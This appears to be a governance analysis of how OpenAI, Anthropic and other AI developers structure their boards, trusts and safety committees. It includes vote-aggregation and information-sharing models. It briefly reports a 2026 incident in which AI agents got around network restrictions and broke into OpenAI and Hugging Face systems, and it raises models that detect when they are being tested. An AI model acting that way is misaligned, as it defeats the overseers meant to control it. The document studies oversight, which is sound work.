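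Fried and Reiter (2026) have the opposite worry, that the guardians of a company's mission may have too much power if they can override investors. Their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, takes its title from the ice cream company whose independent board spent years in conflict with its owner, Unilever. According to Fortune (2026), Fried thinks OpenAI's restructuring left the underlying problem unsolved. The overlap between OpenAI's boards might still reassure others who share his worry, since directors of the Group are unlikely to wreck it.

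The critics seem right that the Foundation is unlikely to replace the Group's directors against their wishes. The overlap matters less for the SSC, which can halt a model release without dismissing anyone.

### Appointments at Anthropic

Anthropic divides power among five classes of stock. The following table shows the arrangement in its preliminary prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026. The company planned to create Classes E and F as part of the share sale.

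| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which covers the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
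| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The letters are easy to mix up. At OpenAI, Class N stock controls the board. At Anthropic, it has almost no votes.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither the founders nor the investors formally choose them. The trustees use the Class T share to elect four directors, the Class T directors, and can also remove them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they dislike a decision, they can advise against it or change the directors.

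The seven founders control the other three seats through the Class F share, and a majority of them decides how to vote it. Holders of Class A shares can vote in the same elections, but the prospectus warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

Under the charter in force in early October 2026, investors elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. The new structure does not reserve a seat for them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a draft from September gave two of the three seats to Dario and Daniela Amodei and did not name the third holder.

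Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, but the founders can sell or give away ordinary shares without reducing their 50.1% control.

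The founders may also confidentially name a ranked list of successors (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). How long founder control could last therefore depends partly on whether successors count towards the minimum of three. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began and the company still calls him a co-founder, but he has no say over the Class F share.

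The Trust's power has no expiry date. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. An outsider who bought up the stock would then need more than one election to replace all the directors.

Directors elected by the Trust make up a majority of Anthropic's board only while all the Trust's seats are filled. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked whether the Trust elects a majority of the board, as Anthropic had promised, and answered "Kinda". The trustees lost their majority when Jay Kreps left, but they could have restored it at any time by filling his seat.

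### Who can overrule or dissolve the Trust?

Anthropic designed the Trust so that a large enough majority of stockholders can change it and its powers without the trustees' consent. This protects stockholders if the trustees act badly, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which lawyers who worked on the Trust published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The required majority grows over time because the lawyers thought the company's commitment should become firmer as its technology became more powerful.

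The threshold of 85% of the stockholders' votes that has since circulated does not come from the company's charter. In the charter in force in early October 2026, loops found nothing that lets stockholders override the Trust. The charter lets the Class T stock become ordinary stock only if the Trust agrees. From this, loops concluded that any power to dissolve the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by then.

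Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which differs from the 85% rule. The employees' votes would presumably come from their Class E shares.

The two accounts may describe different stages. Without the Class F share, a very large majority of stockholders would have to include many of Anthropic's investors. If the rule were still 85% of the general vote, the founders could block any attempt alone, but to succeed in one they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. If the founders and employees can act alone, as Mowshowitz thinks, they no longer need the investors' consent, which would mean Anthropic had replaced the old rule or added a second route. The trust agreement would show which, and it's hard to see a good reason for keeping such an important document private.

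On either account, outside investors can't dissolve the Trust without the founders, who run the company and are best placed to dissolve it.

### Is the Trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post that predates the prospectus, argued that stockholders might be able to overrule or abolish the Trust whenever it got in their way. It also pointed to a clause that lets some groups of stockholders enforce the trust agreement. That clause is probably less alarming than it sounds, because Delaware trusts often have a similar one and it would matter only if the trustees broke the rules.

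The main objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that trustees may avoid using their powers in ways that would provoke others into abolishing those powers. They might, for example, choose directors whom the founders already like. This could happen without any vote against the Trust, so it would be very hard to detect from outside.

One reply is that the Trust still has some power despite these limits. It has put several people on the board, and those directors can vote against management until someone removes them. Overruling the Trust would also publicly embarrass a company that tells customers and investors about its independent trustees. The charter that loops examined requires Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees time to act through their directors.

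Fried and Reiter call the override a "kill switch" and see it as a sensible precaution. They think the danger of installing guardians can explain why Anthropic adopted one. This seems reasonable if the trustees become reckless, since nobody could otherwise remove them, but the override could also be used against trustees who were right.

Calling the Trust "powerless" therefore goes too far, and the Class F share changes the risk it faces. Critics used to fear that investors would abolish the Trust to protect their profits, but investors have little hope of doing so once the founders hold most of the votes. The Trust is weakest in a dispute with the founders, who include the chief executive and the chair of the board. Even then, the founders would need support from others, and on Mowshowitz's reading it would have to come from their own staff. How well this protects the Trust depends on whose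 side the staff would take.

### Founder control at the listed companies

Anthropic's founders have less control over their board than founders at some of its rivals. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned less than a sixth of Meta's shares but had about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. This lets him choose every director. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they can do the same if they agree. SpaceX's listing in 2026 concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to The Jerusalem Post. Microsoft has no controlling stockholder.

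Founder control has become common in new listings. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class have slightly lagged. Investors may therefore have little reason to object to founder control. But these figures only measure returns to stockholders, and a company can produce high returns while harming other people.

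The Jerusalem Post gives an example of what outside stockholders lose. Meta spent years resisting activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. A board that depended on outside stockholders would have had more reason to listen, though it's impossible to know whether it would have acted sooner.

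Nasdaq's rules define a controlled company as one in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, and it doesn't have to leave executive pay and nominations to them. It must still have an independent audit committee. It may choose to follow the ordinary rules instead of using the exemption.

The Reuters report on KSL attributes Anthropic's controlled-company status to the Trust, which elects most of the board. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote is also evidence of control. Controlled-company status frees Anthropic from rules on board independence, which is a little odd because the Trust is meant to keep the board independent.

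Anthropic has used this freedom to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominations and governance committee. OpenAI has not listed its shares, but it could not do the same with Sam Altman, because it promised the attorneys general that only independent directors would sit on the Group's equivalent committee. The Trust elects four of Anthropic's directors whatever the committee recommends, so the difference matters most for the founders' three seats.

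### What the rules require of a candidate

| Rule | What it requires | Required skill |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of OpenAI Group's board | Independence, as judged by that board | None |
| OpenAI Group's three main committees | Independence, for every member | None |
| SSC chair and one other Foundation director | No seat on the Group's board | None |
| Anthropic's Class T directors | Election by the Trust | None known |
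| Anthropic's trustees | No financial stake in the company | Several fields, as an intention |
| Audit committees of Nasdaq companies | Independence, for every member | Financial literacy |

The states' terms for OpenAI's boards don't require any particular skill. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) must stay off the Group's board but could be a lawyer or a banker. OpenAI chose Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher, as chair.

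Anthropic's list of intended fields of expertise for the trustees, which includes AI safety, applies to the group as a whole rather than to any one seat. The list doesn't cover the directors whom the trustees elect. An unpublished voting agreement between the Trust and other parties might contain further conditions, though nothing public suggests that it requires particular skills.

The only firm rule about directors' expertise concerns accounting. Every member of a Nasdaq company's audit committee must be able to read financial statements, and at least one must have a background that makes them financially sophisticated. This applies to controlled companies too. A similar rule for AI developers could require at least one member of the safety committee to be able to evaluate a model's safety tests without relying on the staff who ran them. OpenAI's committee would already meet that requirement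 with Kolter and Christiano as members, but the agreements with the two states would not stop the Foundation from replacing them with people who couldn't evaluate the tests.

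## How is the oversight of AI risk organised on these boards?

OpenAI appears to be the only leading American developer whose board has a committee devoted to AI safety. Anthropic sends safety reports to its whole board and to the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft leave AI risk to committees with many other duties, and their boards hardly appear in their published AI safety policies.

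A board has legal authority over the whole company, so any of these boards could order management to hold a model back. But a board may never use that authority if no director is responsible for looking for problems, or if the evidence arrives too late. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping still makes a difference. A power to warn or recommend doesn't qualify. They also want companies to disclose whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop, because until someone has, the company is only claiming that the power exists.

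### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, soon after the company began training its next frontier model. The committee was not independent at first. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review (OpenAI, 2024). It could only make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone joined the committee in June, when he became a director.

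The committee began with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety and security practices. It recommended, among other things, independent oversight that would exclude Altman. OpenAI accepted this in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September. Altman and Taylor left the committee, and Zico Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee also gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

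OpenAI promised the committee several kinds of information:

- briefings from the company's leadership on the safety evaluations of major releases
- regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models
- reports on problems that appear after a release
- regular contact with members of the safety and security teams

The full board also receives the technical assessments, post-release reports, and periodic briefings on safety and security. The committee approves the company's safety framework, which sets the criteria a model must meet before launch. The committee can thus influence decisions long before it considers a particular model, but only if its members understand the criteria well enough to question them.

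When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the SSC stayed with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation but kept its oversight of the whole organisation, including OpenAI Group. Kolter said in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that the committee, which then had only four members, covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The article's examples range from a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot that harms its users' mental health.

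Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 brought the committee to five members, assuming nobody left. It now has two AI safety researchers (Kolter and Christiano), a retired general (Nakasone), a lawyer (Seligman) and a technology executive (D'Angelo). The last three also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano can halt a release with one more vote from those three.

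### How firm is the power to halt a release?

OpenAI's own descriptions leave some doubt about whether the committee can act alone. The 2024 update gave it oversight of launches "along with the full board". OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, lets the committee review decisions and demand information, but gives the power to reverse a decision to the board. After the restructuring, Fortune described the committee itself as having the authority to halt a release. If that is right, Kolter doesn't have to persuade the full board, most of whose members also help run the business.

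It is also unclear what happens if the committee does nothing. Not For Private Gain describes the Foundation as having "approval rights" over safety and security decisions, which suggests that a model needs approval before release. But under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risks, and the committee may then review it, so a model would be released unless somebody objected.

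An approval requirement and a veto could produce different results even with the same people on the committee. Suppose the SSC gets a long evaluation report two days before a launch and can't tell whether the tests were good enough. If OpenAI needs its approval, the committee can withhold it and ask for more time. If the committee has only a veto, it must stop the launch without being sure that anything is wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, in which the controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

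A power over releases also can't prevent harm that happens earlier. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they describe a 2026 security incident at OpenAI that didn't require one. Between May and July, AI agents in internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The SSC's remit covers OpenAI's safety practices in general, so it could ask about training, but its clearest power is only over releases.

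OpenAI has since moved towards earlier checks. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed early guidelines that would require structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may continue. If the documents went to the SSC, its members could examine them while a model was still in training.

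### Who tells the committee what is going on?

The SSC relies on OpenAI's staff for most of its information. The staff prepare a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the planned protections. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave this group 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% for its ability to challenge management. The second score was lower partly because leadership may decide without the group.

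Two disputes in 2026 raised doubts about this support. The first concerned OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts an August report in the Financial Times that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Even if the work had only moved to other teams, the committee would need to know who was now responsible for it.

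The second dispute began when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The three are hardly neutral, but they knew the work well. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Wang had co-led the safety-case program. If they are right, the SSC's regular contact with safety staff is less informative than it seems. The committee might not notice, because frightened employees can sound much like employees with nothing to report.

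### Anthropic's board and trustees

Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 gave the board no separate risk committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received Capability and Safeguards Reports similar to OpenAI's. They made "the ultimate determination" and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Before Anthropic deployed a model, the trustees also received the Safeguards Report and any internal or external feedback. The board approved the policy, and Anthropic consulted the Trust about changes to it.

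Anthropic has at times said that its board approves new frontier models. Its 2025 policy gave directors a weaker role. They were told about the decision and could intervene if they disagreed. Intervening would have meant overruling Dario Amodei, who makes the decision as chief executive and is also the board's only AI safety researcher.

The trustees can't stop a release, and replacing directors is a clumsy way to settle a question that may be decided within days. But they have no financial stake in the outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that challenges should come from people whose pay and promotion don't depend on a decision going through, and the trustees fit this description better than anyone in management.

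Sending reports to every director means that no small group can keep bad news from the rest, but each director may assume that somebody else has read the technical parts. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with a version that no longer commits it to pause on its own, so who receives which reports may have changed too.

### Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

The listed technology companies oversee AI risk through committees they already had. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee has overseen the company's main risks, though in 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate risk and compliance committee in an antitrust settlement with stockholders. Meta has an audit and risk oversight committee. The environmental, social and public policy committee of Microsoft's board has overseen responsible AI.

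The three companies' AI safety policies describe what managers do and include little about these committees. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, once named three internal councils that might review its most serious risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that it later replaced their names with "appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer tell who would review those risks. Meta refers to a leadership team. Microsoft is more precise, naming the types of senior executive who have the authority to manage risks.

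| Company | Who oversees AI risk for the board | What they receive | Stated power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SSC of the Foundation board | Briefings, technical assessments, monitoring reports | Can halt it |
| Anthropic, board | The whole board (2025 policy) | Capability and Safeguards Reports | General authority only |
| Anthropic, LTBT | The trustees (2025 policy) | The same reports, with feedback | Can only advise |
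| Alphabet | Audit and compliance committee | Not stated in its AI safety policy | General authority only |
| Meta | Audit and risk oversight committee | Not stated in its AI safety policy | General authority only |
| Microsoft | Environmental, social and public policy committee | Not stated in its AI safety policy | General authority only |

A general committee may be a reasonable choice for overseeing AI risk. A large company's audit committee, for example, already has auditors working for it and is used to checking what managers tell it. But its directors also have to deal with accounts, lawsuits and privacy, so they may spend only an hour a quarter on AI safety.

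### What do the framework scores measure?

The most detailed comparison of these arrangements is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored the safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores for each criterion range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four equally weighted areas, including risk governance. Two people assigned the initial scores and two others checked them.

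The median score for risk governance was 20%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 49%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between these figures was larger than in the other three areas, so many of the practices a company lacks are ones that other developers have already promised.

| Company | Board risk committee | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Risk governance overall |
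|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Two developers in the study have a board-level risk committee: OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. The study also counts Anthropic, but gives it only 25% because its board receives reports without having such a committee. Anthropic scores a separate 75% for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which provides oversight from outside the board. Naver's policy lets the board or its risk management committee make the final decision, which is stronger on paper than OpenAI's right to review. However, Naver scores only 10% for its policy as a whole, so a developer can have a strong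 committee even when the rest of its policy is weak.

These scores measure published promises, and companies may do more or less than they promise. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the documentation its policy had led people to expect. The method also rewards having a process whether or not it works well. A company could gain points by promising an outside audit, even if it then hired auditors who know nothing about AI. Another reason for caution, which the researchers disclose, is that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, which came third overall.

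The scores also don't reflect Anthropic's February 2026 policy or the SSC's gaining a second safety researcher later that year. They are still useful for spotting what companies were unwilling to put in writing.

### How do these boards compare with those of other companies?

Expertise in AI or risk management is rare on boards generally. MSCI, which sells company research to investors, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to read the biographies of 24,035 directors of companies in its world stock index in March 2024. It estimated that 2.4% had direct expertise in AI, such as a career in machine learning or an advanced degree in a related field. Another 3.8% figure, for directors who counted as risk-management experts, seems to come from MSCI's usual ratings rather than from GPT-4. About one board in five had an AI expert and 23% had a risk expert, while 97% had someone with financial expertise.

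The AI figure is less reliable than its decimal place implies. Directors' biographies are short, and companies have an interest in making them impressive. Because AI expertise is so rare, even a low error rate can distort the total. If GPT-4 wrongly labelled 1% of the directors as AI experts, that would be about 240 people, or roughly 40% of all the experts it found. MSCI's definition also covers people who build AI, who may know little about its dangers.

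By the strict count, two of the 17 directors of OpenAI and Anthropic, or about 12%, have made a career of managing risk. That is three times MSCI's rate, so these boards don't look short of risk managers by ordinary standards. But the figure would roughly halve if either of the two resigned, and the comparison is limited because most companies in the index don't make a product that its own developers think could cause a catastrophe.

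Newer surveys disagree. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk*, from April 2026, cites a finding that only 13% of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI-related expertise. This is lower than MSCI's one in five, even though the figure is two years newer and covers America's biggest companies. The most likely explanation is a stricter definition of expertise. Axios also cites research by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 39% of Fortune 100 boards had any form of AI oversight. Yet in *Recent Developments for Directors*, the lawyers Thompson, Halverstam and colleagues report that nearly half had assigned AI oversight to a specific committee.

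A committee that deals only with AI is much rarer. Just 6% had one, according to a report by the National Association of Corporate Directors. OpenAI's SSC is therefore unusual even among companies that take AI seriously. Most of the others use AI rather than build it, and their directors worry more about inaccurate answers and leaked data than about a model escaping human control.

### What could a risk officer and internal auditors add?

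A specialist director can read a safety report critically and ask good questions about it, but she usually can't investigate for herself and may not know which tests are missing from it. A chief risk officer and an internal audit team could do much of this checking.

A chief risk officer is a full-time executive who tracks the company's risks and challenges the managers who want to take them. At a frontier AI developer, this person could set limits before training starts, watch for near misses too minor to be reported to the board, and warn directors when a team is close to a limit. This works only if the officer can speak to the board without the chief executive's permission and without risking being fired for it.

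Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to this role. But under the 2025 policy, the officer both approved training and deployment decisions and oversaw how the company carried out the policy, so the officer could end up checking their own decisions. As a partial safeguard, employees could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and the policy promised a way to take complaints about the officer to directors.

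Internal auditors check whether staff follow the rules and whether the company's controls work, and they normally report to a board committee. At an AI developer, they could compare a model's raw test results with the summary that directors received, or check that staff ran every test the company promised. At Blue Bell, an auditor with access to the laboratory results could have told the board about the listeria tests that never appeared in its minutes.

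OpenAI's security incident shows what this kind of checking can find. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues they didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. Before the audit, an expert on the board would have had no reason to ask about the traffic, because the people who might have told her about it didn't know it was important.

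If a company's tests can't detect a dangerous ability, an audit may only confirm that staff ran the tests correctly. Someone also has to judge whether the tests are any good, and this is where a safety researcher on the board is most useful. On paper, OpenAI's board includes safety researchers, but the company scored zero for both a risk officer and internal audit. Anthropic has a risk officer, but none of its outside directors has a background in AI safety research.

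## How could the mix of directors change a decision?

A safety expert who joins a company's board will change a decision only if she understands the issue, receives the relevant facts, speaks up when most of her colleagues disagree, and has the votes or authority to prevail. The company can largely ensure that she understands the issue by choosing the right person, but the other three conditions depend on managers, colleagues and rules.

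### How each condition can fail

Suppose staff report that a new AI model passed all its safety tests. A director from banking may not know to ask whether the model could tell it was being tested, in which case its good behaviour might prove little. An AI safety researcher would probably ask, but she might struggle with other questions, such as whether a delay would breach a contract with a customer.

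Directors can't apply their expertise to facts they never hear about. Managers may withhold those facts, or may not realise that they matter, as with the unauthorised network traffic at OpenAI.

A director who has the facts may still keep quiet. If everyone else seems calm, she may assume that she has missed something, or she may want to save her credibility for a more important disagreement. If she does speak, she may be outvoted, since on a board of seven she needs three others to vote with her. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have no vote on the board of OpenAI Group.

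If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 41% of the time. An expert who always understood the issue would raise that to just 51%. Meeting one condition can also make another less likely, since managers may share less with a more critical director.

### Seven directors and one briefing

Suppose seven directors vote on whether a model is safe to release. Each judges correctly 60% of the time, and their judgments are independent, so one director's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that at least four of them are right is:

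35 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4³ + 21 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4² + 7 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4 + 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.71

There are 35 ways to choose which four directors are right, 21 ways to choose five and 7 ways to choose six. The majority is therefore right 71% of the time, more often than any one director.

Now suppose all seven directors rely on the same management briefing, which points to the right answer 60% of the time. They are either all right or all wrong, so the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single director.

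Replacing one of the seven directors with an expert who is right 80% of the time raises the majority's accuracy only from 71% to 77% if everyone judges independently. If the other six rely on the briefing, they outvote her whenever she disagrees with it, so the majority's accuracy stays at 60% unless she persuades enough of them before the vote.

Discussion can in principle do much better than voting. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows one piece of exonerating evidence that the others don't. Without discussion, each would vote "guilty". If they shared all their evidence, they would have three exonerating pieces against two incriminating ones and might acquit. Directors with different backgrounds could benefit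 in the same way if they tell each other what they know.

### A safety expert with a veto

A veto lets the expert block an unsafe release without a majority, but her mistaken objections also block safe releases. Suppose a developer proposes 100 releases, of which 10 are unsafe. If the expert vetoes 80% of the unsafe ones and 20% of the safe ones, she would block 8 unsafe releases and 18 safe ones.

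| Proposed releases | She blocks | She lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unsafe | 8 | 2 |
| 90 safe | 18 | 72 |

Her vetoes reduce the share of the company's releases that are unsafe from 10% to under 3% (2 of 74). But 18 of her 26 vetoes are mistakes, so management would usually be right to complain. Repeated false alarms might also persuade whoever appoints her to choose someone less cautious.

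She blocks 2.25 safe models for every unsafe one she stops, so her veto is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model does more than 2.25 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The harm from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon easily exceeds that threshold, but the harm from a chatbot that is sometimes rude may not.

The ratio gets worse as unsafe releases become rarer. If only one release in 100 were unsafe, she would block about 25 safe models for every unsafe one. The company could treat her veto as an order to test again, so that a false alarm would delay a safe model for weeks rather than stop its release.

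Even directors who don't understand a proposal may be able to use a veto well. *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) describes a study by Gillette and colleagues in which insiders and outsiders voted on investment projects. The insiders knew which projects were good but preferred to accept every project. The outsiders didn't know, but they could refuse. The average project lost money, so the outsiders could sensibly have refused everything. But in the vast majority of cases, the groups accepted only the good projects, presumably because the insiders knew that pushing bad ones would make the outsiders refuse everything.

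This is less encouraging for AI developers than it seems, because most proposed AI releases probably look good to a board. Harris and Raviv suspect that if the average project were good, the outsiders would approve everything and their veto would be worth nothing. Directors who can't tell which releases are the bad ones likewise have little reason to refuse any.

### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

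Boards both advise and monitor chief executives, and the two jobs can conflict. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a chief executive who has information the board lacks and chooses whether to share it. If he shares it, he gets better advice, but the board can also monitor him more intensively. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so he has more to lose by being open with it. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can be the best choice, because a stricter board may be told less and therefore supervise less well.

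For example, a chief executive with a worrying test result might ask a friendly board for help at once, but wait to tell a strict board until his staff had found a fix. By then, the company could have announced a launch date.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) presents a related economic model in which stockholders choose how friendly the board is. Directors with close social ties to the chief executive tend to make a board friendly. Academics and former regulators tend to make it aggressive, because they may care mostly about their reputations. By that standard, a chief executive might avoid confiding in the two AI safety researchers on OpenAI's board, one a professor and the other a government adviser. The OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman in 2023 also complained that information had been withheld.

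Harris and Raviv mention two remedies from an earlier version of Adams and Ferreira's work. The board could promise not to use what it learns when it judges the chief executive. That might work for near misses, but a board can't promise to ignore a serious danger. The other remedy is to have two boards, one to advise and one to monitor, as many European companies do. OpenAI's two boards share too many members for this to work, since telling one board means telling most of the other.

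The theory matters most where the chief executive controls what the board hears. A committee that can demand documents, or that has internal auditors reporting to it, depends less on what the chief executive chooses to share. Strict directors are therefore more likely to be a good choice at a company that also gives them their own sources of information.

### Should insiders or outsiders control the board?

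Harris and Raviv study boards on which insiders and outsiders each know something useful. The board must choose a number, *s*, such as the size of a factory or how widely to release an AI model. The ideal choice is *a* + *p*. Insiders learn *a* in the course of their work. Outsiders can learn *p*, but only by making an effort, which may fail. Profit falls with the square of the board's error:

profit = maximum profit − (*s* − *a* − *p*)²

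Outsiders want the value of *s* that gives the highest profit. Insiders prefer a value that is higher by *b*, which measures their bias. Whichever group controls the board can make the decision or let the other group make it. Because their aims differ, neither group tells the other everything it knows.

To illustrate the formulas with a simple case, suppose outsiders have nothing to add, so only *a* matters, and *a* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12. Outsiders know insiders are tempted to exaggerate, so they won't believe an exact figure.

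| Insiders' bias | What insiders can credibly reveal | Average loss if insiders decide | Average loss if outsiders decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether *a* is above or below 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Nothing | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | Nothing | 16 | 12 |

The outsiders should let the insiders decide when the bias is 1 or 3, because an informed choice with that much bias is still better than a guess. When the bias is 4, the outsiders should decide themselves, even though they are guessing.

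Harris and Raviv find that when outsiders might have something to add, insiders should control the board if their information is more than six times as important as the outsiders' and also outweighs the insiders' bias. In most other cases outsiders should have control, including when the two groups' information is about equally important.

Who controls the board also affects how hard outsiders work. Only one of them needs to learn *p*, so each is tempted to leave the studying to the others, especially when there are many outsiders. Insider control sometimes motivates them more than outsider control does, because insiders will delegate a decision only to outsiders who have done the work.

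Having a safety researcher as an outside director strengthens the case for giving outsiders control, because she has more relevant knowledge and can apply it to the company's models with less effort. Without such a director, Harris and Raviv's reasoning could support leaving technical decisions to the insiders, unless competition had strongly biased them towards release.

Their assumptions suit factories better than dangerous AI models, though. One is that the outsiders care only about profit, so harm to the public counts only if the company pays for it. Another is that releasing a model too widely is exactly as bad as releasing it too narrowly by the same amount. This second assumption is clearly wrong if the worst outcome is a catastrophe, and correcting it would strengthen the case for giving control to the more cautious group.

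### Do groups use what only one member knows?

Even when the chief executive hides nothing, groups are bad at pooling information. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two had four of each. When every student read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

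In another 38 groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two students read the same two. Each group still had all the information between them, and the students knew that others in their group might have read different things. Only 18% of these groups chose A. Discussion tended to make students remember more of the winner's good points, most of which everyone in the group had already read.

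All seven groups that chose A despite the split information had, by chance, at least two members who favored A from the start. Seven groups are too few to prove much, but this suggests that a lone expert would benefit from an ally.

Researchers have since run many experiments of this kind. In 2009, *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups. Groups that discussed more of what only one member knew performed better, with a correlation of 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But groups spent far more time on facts that everyone already knew (a correlation of 0.69).

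Groups of similar people also shared more information than mixed groups did, even though mixed groups have the most to gain from sharing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to improve a board by making it more varied. Sharing may also help less in business than in the laboratory. The correlation between information sharing of all kinds and performance was 0.42 across all measures of performance, but only 0.21 when studies used objective results, such as profits or scores in a simulation.

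Experienced directors don't seem to do better than students. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who worked in groups of three to choose a manager from three candidates. Eight other board members who saw the complete profiles all picked the same candidate. When the information was split among a group's members, only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose that person.

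Of the 35 groups that began with a majority for one candidate, 29 chose that candidate. In 28 groups, the members began split two to one, and the lone dissenter's candidate won in only four. The board members were nevertheless fairly confident in their decisions and satisfied with how they had reached them.

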